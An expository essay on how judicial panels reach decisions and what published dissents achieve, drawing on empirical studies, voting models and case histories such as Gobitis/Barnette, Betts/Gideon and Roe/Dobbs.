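Judges may move towards their colleagues for several reasons. The agreement of two colleagues is some evidence that they are right. Writing a dissent also takes time, rarely changes the result, and may annoy people the judge will work with for years. *The Behavior of Federal Judges* reports that appeals judges in the minority tend to go along with the majority. When all three judges lean the same way, they may push each other further in that direction, as like-minded people often do. In the model in *Left, Right, and Center* (Spitzer and Talley, 2011), judges choose how much effort to put into learning about a case,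 and this alone can make politically mixed panels vote more moderately.

A judge's reason for changing her vote affects the panel's accuracy. Suppose a judge in the oven case first thinks "spring" is clear, and a colleague then shows her a bakers' trade manual in the record that uses the word to mean the weeks before Easter. If she changes her mind, the votes become less independent but the panel is more likely to be right. If she changes her vote only because she has four other opinions to write that week, the panel loses her independent judgment without becoming more likely to be right. Either way the published vote is 3–0, and a reader who assumes three judges reached the answer independently will trust it too much.

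Kornhauser and Sager recognized that discussion can introduce arguments a judge had missed, but can also discourage unusual ideas, some of which are correct. They thought discussion probably helps on balance, but admitted they had not shown it.

### A lone judge with the law on her side

A colleague with different politics might also make the majority follow the law. *Judicial Partisanship and Obedience to Legal Doctrine* (Cross and Tiller, 1998) tested this with the *Chevron* doctrine, which the Supreme Court laid down in 1984 and abandoned in 2024. The doctrine required judges to accept a government agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute, even if they would have read it differently.

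Cross and Tiller collected decisions in which the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., applied the doctrine between 1991 and 1995. They noted whether each panel accepted the agency's reading and whether the majority would probably have liked the resulting policy. They assumed, for example, that two Republican appointees would dislike a strict pollution rule.

When the majority probably disliked the agency's policy, panels whose members all came from one party accepted the agency's reading in 7 of 21 cases (33 percent). Panels with one member from the other party did so in 47 of 76 (62 percent). When the majority probably liked the policy, both kinds of panel usually accepted the agency's reading, in 71 and 84 percent of cases.

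Two judges can outvote a third whatever her politics, so votes alone do not explain the difference. Cross and Tiller call the third judge a whistleblower. If the majority bends the doctrine, she can threaten to expose this in a published dissent. She can also point it out in private, and her colleagues may realize they had talked themselves into the result they wanted. Cross and Tiller think the private route is more likely, because the Supreme Court reviews very few cases and had little reason to reverse conservative decisions at the time.

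The evidence is thin. If four more of the 21 one-party panels had accepted the agency's reading, their acceptance rate would have been 52 percent. Rejecting a reading was not always disobedience either, since the doctrine let judges do so when the reading contradicted a clear statute. A later study of more than 1,600 decisions found no whistleblower effect. The researchers' Law & Liberty article, *The Federalist Society's Chevron Deference Dilemma*, reports that mixed and one-party panels were equally likely to apply the doctrine, and that agencies won equally often before both.

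The idea is still plausible when a judge can point to something definite. If the majority has overlooked a binding precedent, one colleague who has read it can be enough to correct the mistake. But if the judges disagree about what a contract is, as in the oven case, the third judge has nothing comparable to show the other two.

### The doctrinal paradox

Judges who vote on a case usually must answer more than one question, and combining their answers can produce a contradiction. Kornhauser and Sager call this the doctrinal paradox. Suppose a different panel hears the bakery's appeal. It should reverse only if the trial judge was wrong to exclude the emails and the mistake affected the verdict.

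| | Was excluding the emails a mistake? | If so, did it affect the verdict? | Reverse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge B | Yes | No | No |
| Judge C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge is logical. If they vote by outcome (whether to reverse), the bakery loses 2–1. If they vote by premise (each question separately), one majority finds a mistake and another finds that it affected the verdict, so the bakery wins. In Kornhauser and Sager's own example, from *The Many as One* (2004), the judges decide whether there was a valid contract and whether somebody broke it.

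Voting by premise can also hurt the person who appeals. In *Unpacking the Court*, a prisoner claims that the police coerced his confession and that jury selection was discriminatory. Either would be enough for a new trial. One judge accepts the first claim, another accepts the second, and the third rejects both. The court would order a new trial 2–1 if it voted by outcome, but if it votes by premise, it rejects each claim 2–1 and the man stays in prison. Kornhauser and Sager thought it unfair to keep him in prison when two of his three judges believed his trial was defective.

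They also saw a case for voting by premise, because a court that decides each question separately can give later courts the guidance they need on what counts as a coerced confession.

Neither method is clearly more accurate. Voting by premise corrects more of the errors that affected the verdict, but it also reverses more judgments that should stand. Suppose each judge answers each of the two questions about the emails correctly 70 percent of the time, and that the answers are independent. If both answers should be yes, because there was a mistake and it affected the verdict, the court reverses 61 percent of the time when it votes by premise and 49 percent when it votes by outcome. If only one answer should be yes, the court wrongly reverses 17 percent of the time by premise and 11 percent by outcome.

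Some philosophers want a political community to be as consistent in its decisions as a single sensible person. Philip Pettit concludes that a group should follow its collective reasons even when most members dislike the outcome. Kornhauser and Sager reply that the ideal of consistency doesn't determine whether the group should follow its majority on the reasons or its majority on the outcome, because in these cases it cannot follow both.

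In an earlier article, *The One and the Many*, Kornhauser and Sager (1993) proposed that the judges first discuss and then vote on which method suits the case. They would consider, for example, how serious the consequences are and whether the result or the reasons matter more. But the judges will often know which side each method favors. In the bakery's appeal, Judges B and C want to affirm, and they can get that result by choosing to vote by outcome.

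Contradictions can also build up over several cases. Kornhauser and Sager imagine three judges with different theories of free speech. By 2–1 votes, the court upholds a ban on false advertising but strikes down bans on handing out leaflets in public and on corporate campaigning in referendums. The court is consistent in that it would decide the same cases the same way again. But none of the judges believes in the rule its decisions imply, and there may be no sensible principle behind that rule.

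Courts mostly deal with this by requiring less agreement on reasons than on results. Levmore, in *Ruling Majorities and Reasoning Pluralities*, asks why many appeal courts require a majority for the outcome but accept a plurality, the largest group of judges, for the reasoning. Part of his answer is that votes among three or more options can cycle. Suppose three judges must choose among admitting all emails, admitting only answered ones, and leaving the matter to the legislature. If each ranks the options differently, one majority may prefer the first to the second, another the second to the third, and another the third to the first. A series of votes would then settle nothing. A choice between affirming and reversing cannot cycle, because there are only two options.

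### How many judges, and how many votes

A court can also change the number of votes needed to reverse. *Five to Four*, an article in the *Yale Law Journal*, points out that people who defend the courts' power to strike down laws often say they distrust majority rule, yet accept it among judges. Kornhauser and Sager note that a simple majority treats reversing a right decision and upholding a wrong one alike, while requiring four of five votes to reverse would protect more right decisions but also more wrong ones.

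Suppose a trial court decides 80 of 100 cases correctly, and all 100 go to a panel of five independent judges who are each right 70 percent of the time. If a simple majority can reverse, the panel corrects about 17 of the 20 wrong decisions but overturns 13 of the right ones, leaving 84 right. If reversal takes four votes, the panel corrects only about 11 wrong decisions but overturns just 2 or 3 right ones, leaving 88 right. The stricter rule helps here because the trial court is usually right. If the trial court had got half its cases wrong, the stricter rule would leave 75 right and the simple majority 84.

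Levmore, in *Appellate Panels and Second Opinions*, proposes using fewer judges, with one judge usually reviewing a decision alone. If she agrees with the trial judge, the appeal is over. If she wants to reverse, a second reviewing judge joins, and the majority of the three votes, counting the trial judge's, decides the appeal.

If all three judges are independent and each is right 70 percent of the time, this procedure is right 78.4 percent of the time, the same as a panel of three new judges. In 58 of 100 appeals, the first reviewer agrees with the trial judge and nobody else has to read the case. A second reviewer reads the other 42, so the 100 appeals take 142 readings instead of the 300 a new panel would need.

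The saving depends on the trial judge being as reliable as the reviewers. If a hurried trial judge is right only 60 percent of the time, Levmore's procedure gets 74 percent of cases right, while three new judges would still get 78 percent. The saving also depends on the judges making their errors independently. The first reviewer knows how the trial judge ruled, and if both take the same mistaken view for granted, the appeal ends before a second reviewer sees it.

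## What a published dissent does

In the oven case, the third appeal judge dissented because he thought everybody knows when spring ends. The workshop still lost in that court, and his dissent bound no other judge. But the workshop's lawyer could quote it when she asked the state supreme court to take the case, and four justices later agreed with him.

Judges and scholars describe four ways a dissent can help correct errors. It can make the majority answer an objection before the decision comes out, alert a higher court, show lawyers how to frame the next case, and keep an argument available to later judges.

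### Making the majority answer an objection

Judges circulate drafts before they publish a decision, so the majority's author sees the dissent in time to respond. *The Role of Dissenting Opinions* (2007), by Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, gives an example from 1996, when she wrote the Supreme Court's opinion that the Virginia Military Institute, a state college, could not refuse to admit women. Justice Antonin Scalia dissented. She told the Academy of Achievement that he brought her a nearly finished draft early, to give her as much time as possible to answer it. He had criticized everything, down to a footnote, and she spent the whole weekend thinking about a reply. She thought the published opinion was far better than her first draft, though the result was the same.

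Sometimes a draft dissent changes the result too. Ginsburg once drafted a dissent for herself and one colleague, and it won over enough of the other justices to become the opinion of the Court. Paul Clement, a lawyer who used to represent the government before the Supreme Court, concludes that the public sees "nothing but failed dissents", according to Pacific Legal Foundation's *Supreme Court dissents' role in shaping our laws*.

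But justices who switch sides after the first vote mostly join the majority, according to a study of the Supreme Court's 1969 to 1985 terms cited by Epstein, Landes and Posner in *Why (and When) Judges Dissent*. At least one justice switched in 37 percent of cases. Justice White, for example, switched in 3 percent of the cases in which he first voted with the majority and in 23 percent of those in which he first voted with the minority.

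Epstein and his colleagues also used the length of majority opinions to measure how much work a dissent makes for the majority. In 1,025 published decisions of the federal appeals courts, majority opinions averaged 4,733 words when a judge dissented and 3,354 when nobody did. Judge Donald warns that hard cases produce both long opinions and dissents. The gap was still about 1,380 words after the researchers adjusted for factors such as the court's caseload and whether it reversed. In the Supreme Court, a single dissent was associated with about 1,000 extra words in the majority opinion if the majority mentioned the dissent, and with few if it did not. This suggests that majorities spend effort answering dissents, but a longer opinion may be no better reasoned.

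Scalia believed that the prospect of a dissent improved the Court's reasoning. *Minority Will?* (England and Clark, 2025) quotes him calling it "a sure cure for laziness". He also thought that a disproportionate share of the Court's badly reasoned decisions were unanimous.

England and Clark built a mathematical model of this competition. Each author chooses a legal position and a level of quality, *q*, which takes effort. With probability π, later judges apply the dissent's account of the law instead of the majority's. A dissenter who writes at quality *q* gains π*q* and loses *cq*² to effort, where *c* measures how burdensome effort is. The best choice is therefore *q* = π/(2*c*). If *c* is 1, a dissenter with a 20 percent chance of influence chooses a quality of 0.1, and one with a 40 percent chance chooses 0.2. A better dissent also appeals more to the judge in the middle, so the majority's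 author has to write a better opinion to keep that judge's vote.

The model is theoretical and uses no data. In it, "quality" means how predictably later judges will apply an opinion as its author intended, so this kind of competition could produce a very clear statement of a bad rule.

*Dred Scott* (1857) shows that answering a dissent may achieve little. The Supreme Court held by 7–2 that people of African descent whose ancestors had come as slaves could never be American citizens. Justice Curtis objected in his dissent that black people had been citizens of at least five states when the country was founded. The majority's author revised his written opinion to counter a harsh attack, according to *Dissenting Opinion*, but did not change the conclusion.

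### Alerting a higher court or a legislature

An appeals court judge can use a dissent to warn the Supreme Court that the majority has disobeyed a precedent, or that the question is difficult and important. Epstein and colleagues compared 650 petitions that the Court granted between its 1986 and 1993 terms with a random sample of 705 that it refused. They estimated that the Court took 1.7 percent of cases without a dissent in the appeals court and 9.0 percent of cases with one.

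These figures are not adjusted for other reasons to take a case, such as a conflict between appeals courts, which might also make a dissent more likely. Studies that did adjust for such reasons also found that a dissent made the Court more likely to take a case. Even so, the Court turned down about 91 of every 100 cases with a dissent.

The losing party can also complain to the higher court that the majority ignored a precedent. In England and Clark's model, well-informed litigants do this so well that dissents aren't needed to alert the higher court, but dissents remain useful as a sign of a case's importance. This makes sense, because every losing party calls its own case important, while a judge has less to gain from saying so.

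Dissents may also address legislators. Lilly Ledbetter was an area manager at a Goodyear tire plant, and by the end of 1997 she earned much less than the fifteen men in similar jobs. A jury found that Goodyear had underpaid her because of her sex. In 2007 the Supreme Court voted 5–4 to throw out the verdict because she had not complained within 180 days of each decision about her pay. Ginsburg wrote in dissent that an employee may not know within that time what her colleagues earn, and that Congress should correct the Court's reading of the statute. Feldman reports in *Empirical SCOTUS* that members of Congress quoted Ginsburg in their debates. Congress then passed a new law in 2009.

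The dissent clearly gave them material, though some of them might have acted without it. The new law also declared the Court's decision contrary to what Congress had intended. But a different Congress had passed the original statute in 1964, so the declaration does not prove that the Court misread the statute.

### Showing lawyers how to frame the next case

Justice William Brennan said that a dissent can give lawyers and lower courts practical guidance, such as ways to distinguish later cases. In one version, which he called "damage control," the dissenter stresses the limits of a majority opinion that he thinks is too broad. In the oven case, a dissenter in the state supreme court might have written that the majority's ruling covers only words with calendar dates. The grape grower's lawyer could then have argued that "harvest" has no such dates, without asking a court to overrule the oven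 case.

England and Clark give a real example. In two cases in the early 1960s, the Supreme Court held that official prayers and Bible readings in public schools were unconstitutional. Justice Potter Stewart, the only dissenter in both cases, argued that a government trying to be neutral must not put religion at a disadvantage, and that the Constitution's ban on an established church was meant to prevent coercion. Lawyers and campaigning groups took up both arguments and eventually won cases about religious displays and school funding. It is hard to say how much they owed to Stewart, because the Court's membership changed in the meantime and the lawyers might have thought of the arguments without him.

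Dissents probably influence lower courts more than citation counts suggest. In Epstein and colleagues' sample of Supreme Court cases with one dissenting opinion, federal appeals courts later cited the majority opinion 145 times on average and the dissent 1.5 times. But a lawyer can borrow a dissent's argument without naming its source, and has good reason to do so before judges who must follow the majority.

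Nothing in this process favors correct dissents. A lawyer can use a mistaken one just as easily to narrow a sound decision.

### Keeping an argument for later judges

Charles Evans Hughes, who later became Chief Justice, wrote in 1928 that a dissent in a court of last resort is "an appeal to the brooding ...". He hoped that a later decision might correct the court's error. Derrington (2021), in *I Dissent; But Why?*, quotes the passage and draws on some Australian and English experience to discuss when such appeals can work.

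A published dissent needs a court that can change its mind. Lord Denning sat in the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, from 1957 to 1962, when it considered itself absolutely bound by its own decisions. He left for the Court of Appeal, one level down, because he was too often in the minority and thought dissents in the Lords did no good. In 1966 the Lords announced that they would depart from earlier decisions when it seemed right to do so.

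The dissenter must also give reasons. In *Buck v. Bell* (1927), the Supreme Court allowed Virginia to sterilize a woman it considered "feeble minded". Donald recounts that the only trace of disagreement is a closing sentence saying that Justice Butler dissents. Later judges could see that he had objected, but not why. Smelcer, in *The Evolution of Dissent in the United States Supreme Court*, found that later Courts were more likely to cite and discuss dissents that were clearly written and legally well crafted.

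Epstein and colleagues examined 206 lone dissents and found that the Supreme Court never cited 175 of them again. Feldman counted 111 citations of earlier concurrences and 83 of earlier dissents in the Court's majority opinions from the 2016 to 2018 terms.

A preserved argument may also turn out to be unnecessary. Derrington describes a shipment of leather that was stolen from a sealed container before it reached the ship. An Australian court held that the buyer had no insurable interest yet, because under the old rule the risk passed only when goods crossed the ship's rail. Michael Kirby, dissenting, thought the law should adapt to containers. Some years later, Australia's law reform commission considered his view and left the matter to contracts. Traders adopted new standard terms that dealt with the problem.

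### The case for speaking with one voice

The American appeals judge Learned Hand thought that dissent could be "disastrous because disunity cancels the impact of monolithic solidarity". He meant that a court depends on its authority because it has no army. If the bakery's owner reads that three of seven justices agreed with her, she may conclude that the majority's opinions decided her case, rather than the law.

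Ginsburg defended dissents but thought that unanimity sometimes matters a great deal. All nine justices joined the opinion in *Brown v. Board of Education* (1954), which held that states could not segregate their schools by race. When Arkansas officials resisted, all nine jointly signed the opinion ordering them to obey.

The European courts that keep their votes secret take Hand's view further. Ginsburg explains that secrecy is thought to make the law look stable, and that it suits systems where judges start their careers soon after university. Promotion in these systems generally depends on senior judges, so publicly contradicting one might hurt a young judge's career. Secrecy could therefore make judges more willing to disagree in private.

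Hughes answered the argument about authority by saying that public confidence ultimately depends on the judges' character and independence. He thought it better for them to disagree openly than to sacrifice their independence for unanimity. Scalia added that when a decision turns out to be a terrible mistake, it helps a court's reputation if some of its members saw the danger. Hand and Hughes were making opposite guesses about how the public reacts.

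Keeping votes secret hinders error correction mainly by withholding information. When independent judges publish their votes, readers can tell unanimous decisions from divided ones, which are less reliable and deserve a second look.

### Sherry's proposal to abolish separate opinions

The American law professor Suzanna Sherry wants the Supreme Court to give up dissents and concurrences. She argues, as Frost summarizes in *Academic highlight*, that several justices have become celebrities with liberal or conservative fans, which makes the public see them as politicians and tempts them to write for their supporters. Sherry proposes that Congress require a single unsigned opinion in each case, with no vote count. If no majority can agree on the reasons, the Court would announce only whether it affirms or reverses. Justices would then have more reason to write opinions that at least four others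 could accept.

Sherry concedes that her plan would make the Court less transparent and accountable, give lawyers less guidance, and slow the development of the law. She also recognizes the historical value of some dissents, such as the one in *Plessy v. Ferguson*, the 1896 decision that upheld segregation. A favorable review in Jotwell, written after a draft of the Court's 2022 abortion decision leaked, called her plan more achievable than adding seats to the Court.

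Under Sherry's rule about reasons, the Court would withhold its reasons when the justices disagreed about them most. In *Trump v. Cook*, the four justices in the minority split among three opinions. If a fifth justice had joined them under that rule, the lower courts might have received only one line. Justices could still send each other draft dissents, but the majority would have less reason to answer an objection that nobody outside the Court could read.

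The Volokh Conspiracy's *Anonymous Supreme Court Opinions* (2010) proposes a compromise in which justices could still publish dissents and concurrences, but every opinion would be anonymous, with a label such as "Dissenting Opinion 1 (for three Justices)". People would guess who wrote what, but no justice could claim the credit. This would address much of Sherry's complaint about celebrity and keep the objections available to lawyers and later judges.

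### Dissenting again after losing

A justice who is outvoted can accept the decision as a precedent in the next case or reject it again. Allison Orr Larsen, a law professor at William & Mary, calls the second choice a perpetual dissent. According to William & Mary Law School's *Professor Allison Orr Larsen's Work Featured in The New York Times*, she found that every justice who served between 1986 and 2005 had done it. She could not find a pattern, and the choice did not seem to depend on how strongly the justice felt, how recent the precedent was or how close the vote had been. Often the justices just wanted to be consistent with themselves.

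Larsen thinks repeated dissents can communicate something if justices use them rarely and deliberately. Otherwise, she says in ABA Journal's *How Many Times Should a Justice Dissent on the Same Issue?*, they are hard to reconcile with the principle that a court ordinarily follows its own decisions. The best-known example is the refusal of Justices Brennan and Marshall to accept the death penalty after the Court upheld it in 1976. Heintz, in *Sustained dissent and the extended deliberative process*, puts their dissents on the issue at more than 2,100.

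One of Heintz's two grounds for defending repeated dissents is that a new case can test the old rule on new facts. In 1995 the Supreme Court held that Congress could not use its power over interstate commerce to ban guns near schools, because having a gun there is not an economic activity. Five years later it applied the same reasoning to a law on violence against women. The four dissenters repeated their objection, which Heintz thinks was stronger in the second case.

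His other defense is that a justice who pretends to accept a precedent may distort it. In 2006 four justices who had dissented from a ruling on states' immunity from lawsuits won a fifth vote. They left the ruling in place but read it so narrowly that Justice Thomas, now in dissent, said he would have found their decision easier to understand if they had openly overruled it.

The first defense of repeated dissents works only when the justice writes something new about the new case. Brennan and Marshall mostly repeated one sentence. Anyone who treats dissents as evidence should also count a justice's repeated dissents on the same point as one reason to doubt the rule.

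### Why judges keep disagreements to themselves

Many disagreements among judges never become public, which Epstein and colleagues attribute to "dissent aversion". A dissent takes the dissenter's time and makes more work for the majority, and colleagues who resent the extra work may be less accommodating in the next case. The dissenter can also expect very little influence. Of 80 dissents in the appeals courts, judges of the same court never cited 72, and other appeals courts never cited 75.

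A judge who dissents often may also lose credibility. A young lawyer who met Donald at a convention exclaimed, "Oh, you are the dissenting judge!" Justice Stone wrote to a friend in 1935 that if he wrote separately every time he disagreed, people would stop reading him. Justice Brandeis wrote complete dissents and then withheld them because the majority had made changes or because he expected the decision to do little harm.

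The figures fit this account. At least one justice dissented in 62 percent of Supreme Court cases, but only 8 percent of published appeals court decisions had a dissent. Nine judges will disagree more often than three, but this explains only part of the gap. If each judge independently had a 70 percent chance of favoring the appellant, three would split 63 percent of the time and nine would split 96 percent of the time. The Supreme Court also picks harder cases, which must account for some of the rest. Comparing the appeals courts with one another between 1990 and 2006 gives better evidence. When judges had 10 percent more cases each, their dissent rate was about 7 percent lower.

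Epstein and colleagues imagine a court with five Republican and seven Democratic appointees, who sit in random panels of three. When a panel includes both parties, the outnumbered judge disagrees with the other two in 40 percent of cases, but publishes a dissent in only a quarter of those. The court then produces about 8 dissents in every 100 cases, close to the real figure, although its judges disagree in about 32. In about 24 of the 92 decisions that look unanimous, a judge disagreed but did not publish a dissent.

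A judge's silence is therefore weak evidence that the judge agreed. In the earlier example, three independent judges are each right 70 percent of the time. If outvoted judges always dissent, unanimous decisions are right 93 percent of the time. If three out of four outvoted judges keep quiet, 84 percent of decisions look unanimous, and only 80 percent of those are right.

Law & Liberty's *The Indispensability of Judicial Dissent* argues that judges should dissent whenever they disagree, because the public pays them for their honest view of the law. That would make unanimity more informative, but readers could no longer tell from a dissent's publication that the judge considered the objection serious rather than minor.

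Epstein and colleagues also see a reason to distrust published dissents. If the majority usually gives way to a whistleblower who can prove that it has distorted a precedent, the published dissents will tend to come from judges who had no such proof.

### Sincere dissenters and devil's advocates

If disagreement is useful but unpleasant, a group could assign someone to disagree. Psychologists have tested whether such a devil's advocate works as well as someone who sincerely disagrees.

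Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent*, had small groups discuss a problem while one person argued against the rest. In some groups, that person sincerely held the minority view. In others, the members knew that the person had been asked to play devil's advocate, and the advocate's own opinion was unknown, matched the assigned position, or opposed it. Sincere dissent led the other members to think of more and better solutions than any of the three kinds of advocate did, even the one who believed the assigned position.

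In a related experiment from the same year, Nemeth, Connell, Rogers and Brown found that a devil's advocate led people to think up more arguments for what they already believed. This may be because people feel they have considered the other side after hearing someone pretend to hold it.

These experiments measured people's thoughts and proposals, so they cannot show that sincere dissent produces correct decisions. Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey (2002) compared sincere dissent with a devil's advocate in groups of three drawn from 201 employees and managers. They recorded whether each group, when it could ask for more information, mainly chose articles that supported its first preference. Sincere dissent reduced this bias more than a devil's advocate did.

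### When every member is wrong

In *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations* (2006), Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues asked 135 groups of three people to choose among four job candidates. The task had a known best answer, but the researchers divided the information so that no member could identify the best candidate alone.

In a simplified example, three members choose between two candidates, Anna and Ben. Anna has four strengths, and all three members know them. Ben has six, but each member knows only two of them, with no overlap. Each member therefore sees four strengths against two and prefers Anna. If they pooled what they know, they would prefer Ben, by six strengths to four.

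Groups whose members all first favored the same wrong candidate almost never chose the best one. Groups whose members began with different preferences did so significantly more often, even when all of those preferences were wrong. They did better still if one member favored the best candidate from the start. The groups that disagreed discussed the candidates more intensively, which explained much of their advantage. Their discussions were also somewhat less one-sided.

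Lu, Yuan and McLeod (2012) combined 65 studies and found that groups were eight times less likely to reach the best answer when the information was divided among members than when every member had all of it. They did not test whether dissent remedies this.

A mistaken dissenter can therefore help a group find the right answer if the members hold the necessary facts between them. Judges on appeal read the same record, so they have less to pool than the people in these experiments, though in a long case each may have noticed different pages. The participants also disagreed before they decided, so the experiments are more relevant to a draft dissent that colleagues read while they can still change their votes than to a dissent published with the judgment. The seven justices in the oven case could not have settled by pooling facts whether a contract consists of its words or of what the parties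 intended.

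## When a dissent later becomes law

The three dissenters in the oven case wanted to abolish the plain-words rule, and nine years later their court abolished it. When a later majority adopts a dissent's position, that does not show that the dissent was correct, although lawyers often say the dissenters have been vindicated. Citing a dissent does not show that it was correct either, and judges may cite a dissent without adopting its position, or the reverse.

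A dispute over state employees' wages shows that a dissent isn't proved right when a later court adopts it. In *Maryland v. Wirtz* (1968), the U.S. Supreme Court held, with two justices dissenting, that Congress could apply its minimum wage and overtime rules to workers in state schools and hospitals. In 1976 the Court overruled that decision 5–4 in *National League of Cities v. Usery*, siding with the two dissenters. In 1985 it overruled the 1976 decision, again 5–4, in *Garcia*, siding with the four dissenters of 1976. Justice Rehnquist, who lost in 1985, wrote that he expected his side to win a majority again. The relevant words of the Constitution were the same throughout, so if later adoption proved a dissent right, Congress would both have this power and lack it.

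### The flag-salute cases

In 1935 a school board in Minersville, Pennsylvania, expelled twelve-year-old Lillian Gobitas and her ten-year-old brother, William, because they would not salute the flag. They were Jehovah's Witnesses and considered the salute idolatry. The Supreme Court decided their case, *Minersville School District v. Gobitis*, in June 1940, while the German army was advancing through France, and sided with the school board 8–1. Justice Frankfurter wrote that a country needs unity, and that school boards know better than judges how to encourage it in children. Only Justice Stone dissented. He objected that the board was forcing children to express something they did not believe, and that the Court was leaving a small, unpopular minority at the mercy of the majority.

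In the following weeks, mobs attacked Jehovah's Witnesses in many towns. Two years later the Court upheld a local tax on people who sold religious pamphlets. Justices Black, Douglas and Murphy dissented and added, unprompted, that they now thought they had voted the wrong way in *Gobitis*. A federal court in West Virginia then noted that seven of the justices who had decided *Gobitis* were still on the Supreme Court, and that four of them had now said publicly that it was wrong. The judges refused to follow it, although only the Supreme Court could overrule it.

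The Supreme Court did so in *West Virginia State Board of Education v. Barnette* (1943), 6–3. Besides Stone, the majority consisted of the three justices who had changed their minds and two new ones, Jackson and Rutledge. Both changes were necessary. The Court would have upheld the salute 6–3 if the three had kept their old views, and 5–4 if the two justices who retired had stayed and voted as before.

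Black and Douglas explained that they had supported the 1940 ruling because they were reluctant to let the Constitution prevent states from regulating conduct the states thought harmful. They still accepted that principle, but after long reflection they thought they had misapplied it. Jackson's majority opinion relied mainly on freedom of speech, so it also protected children whose objections were not religious. The Court therefore adopted Stone's result, but for a somewhat broader reason.

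Few American lawyers now defend *Gobitis*. Black and Douglas's explanation is good evidence that argument contributed to the change, because they judged their earlier votes by a standard they had held at the time. But events may have moved them too. By 1943 the country was at war with Germany, and the outstretched-arm salute that schools then required looked much like the Nazi one. The mob violence was at least relevant to the argument, since Frankfurter had defended the salute as a means to national unity.

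Frankfurter did not change his mind. In his 1943 dissent he wrote that as a Jew he belonged to a persecuted minority, but that his personal sympathies should not affect how he read the Constitution. He and Jackson disagreed about how far judges should overrule elected officials, and *Barnette* did not settle that question.

### The right-to-counsel cases

Smith Betts, a farm hand in Maryland, was on trial for robbery and could not afford a lawyer. He asked the judge to appoint one, but the county provided lawyers only in murder and rape cases. Betts questioned the witnesses himself and was sentenced to eight years in prison. In *Betts v. Brady* (1942), the Supreme Court upheld his conviction 6–3. Justice Roberts wrote that a state had to provide a lawyer only if the defendant's particular circumstances would otherwise make the trial unfair. He thought Betts, who was 43 and of ordinary intelligence,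 could defend himself in a simple case. Justice Black dissented, joined by Douglas and Murphy. He wrote that refusing to appoint lawyers for defendants who couldn't afford them put innocent people in greater danger of conviction merely because they were poor.

In 1961 Florida tried Clarence Earl Gideon for breaking into a poolroom. He too asked for a lawyer, was refused, and defended himself. He sent the Supreme Court a petition from prison, written in pencil. The Court took the case, appointed a leading lawyer to argue it for him, and overruled *Betts* 9–0 in *Gideon v. Wainwright* (1963), with Black writing the opinion.

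No justice had changed his mind. All six members of the *Betts* majority had left, and only Black and Douglas remained from 1942. Still, there is evidence beyond the votes that the Court was correcting an error, and not just that new judges had new opinions. Presidents of both parties had appointed the nine justices. Twenty-two states asked the Court to overrule *Betts*, and only two supported Florida, even though the states would have to pay for the lawyers.

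The *Betts* rule had also worked badly. Justice Harlan wrote in a concurrence that he could find no case since 1950 in which the Court had applied the rule and let a state deny a defendant a lawyer. State courts were still denying them, so the rule mostly produced litigation. Harlan thought *Betts* deserved "a more respectful burial", but he agreed that it should be overruled.

Black accepted the test that the *Betts* majority had used, whether a right is fundamental to a fair trial, and argued that they had got the answer wrong. He didn't rely on his own theory that the Fourteenth Amendment obliges the states to respect the whole Bill of Rights, which most of his colleagues rejected. A justice who had joined the *Betts* majority could therefore have accepted his argument without giving up any general view about the Constitution.

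When Florida retried Gideon, he had a lawyer, who cast doubt on the main prosecution witness. The jury acquitted Gideon. One acquittal is some evidence against Roberts's factual assumption that an ordinary person can manage a simple trial alone, though it doesn't show what the Constitution requires.

### The abortion cases

In *Roe v. Wade* (1973), the Supreme Court held by 7–2, with Justices White and Rehnquist dissenting, that the Constitution protects a woman's right to have an abortion. In *Planned Parenthood v. Casey* (1992), the Court kept the right by 5–4 but let states regulate abortion more, as long as they did not place an "undue burden" on women before the fetus could survive outside the womb. Justice O'Connor had proposed such a test in a 1983 dissent, as Hamm (2018) recounts in a SCOTUSblog post. She co-wrote the main opinion in *Casey* with two other justices, so her dissent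 became law in a decision that kept most of *Roe*.

In *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization* (2022), five justices overruled both decisions and left abortion to legislatures. This vindicated White and Rehnquist in the sense that a later majority took their side, but whether the Court corrected an error or made one is still in dispute.

Justice Alito, for the majority, argued that the Constitution does not mention abortion and that a right to it had no roots in American history. By his count, 28 of the 37 states had made abortion a crime at every stage of pregnancy by 1868, when the Fourteenth Amendment took effect. The three dissenters answered that women could not vote in 1868, so the laws of that year are a poor guide to what liberty should include for women. They also wrote that two generations had relied on *Roe*, and that the Court was overruling it only because the Court's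 members had changed.

Alito cited *Barnette* as a precedent, writing that nothing had changed in the three years before that 1943 decision except that the Court had recognised its mistake. But in *Barnette* three of the justices who had made the mistake recognised it themselves, and no justice did so in *Dobbs*. Clarence Thomas was the only justice left from 1992, and he had wanted to overrule *Roe* then. Donald Trump had appointed three members of the new majority, after predicting in a 2016 debate that *Roe* would fall automatically because he would choose justices who opposed abortion.

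When a president chooses judges partly for their expected view of a question, their votes on it add little evidence about the right answer, though the answer they reach may still be correct. The legal scholar John Hart Ely, who said he would have voted for legal abortion as a legislator, argued in 1973 that *Roe* had no basis in the Constitution. His criticism deserves more weight than the same criticism from an opponent of abortion, because he liked the result. But it does not settle the matter, since other scholars who read *Roe* just as carefully thought that better arguments could support the decision.

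The disagreement over *Roe* is mostly about how to interpret the Constitution, so more votes will not resolve it. If a future court restores *Roe*, it will vindicate the 2022 dissenters in the same sense that *Dobbs* vindicated White and Rehnquist.

### How often later majorities use a dissent

The political scientists Rachael Hinkle and Michael Nelson collected 5,795 dissents that Supreme Court justices wrote from 1937 to 2014. According to Hamm, they found that later majority opinions had cited 923 of them (16 percent) at least once without disapproval.

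Hinkle and Nelson also found that dissents had more effect on later law if they used more negative emotional words or more words that are rare in legal writing. Positive words made no difference. O'Connor's 1983 dissent had 55 negative words and 126 unusual ones, compared with averages of 27 and 31. Hinkle and Nelson think that judges and lawyers remember such dissents better. If so, the 923 dissents were selected partly for being memorable, and mistaken dissents can be as memorable as sound ones.

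Not all of the 923 cited dissents were adopted, since a majority can cite a dissent just for a fact, a date or a good phrase. Overrulings are much rarer than such citations. Pew Research Center's *How often does the Supreme Court overturn its own decisions?* counts 236 rulings that overturned an earlier one, out of 29,202 from the Court's beginnings through its 2024 term. Of those 236, 200 date from the 1925 term or later. Even if each of the 200 had adopted two dissents, they would account for fewer than half of the 923. Some of the rest may have become law without any overruling, in cases the earlier decision did not cover.

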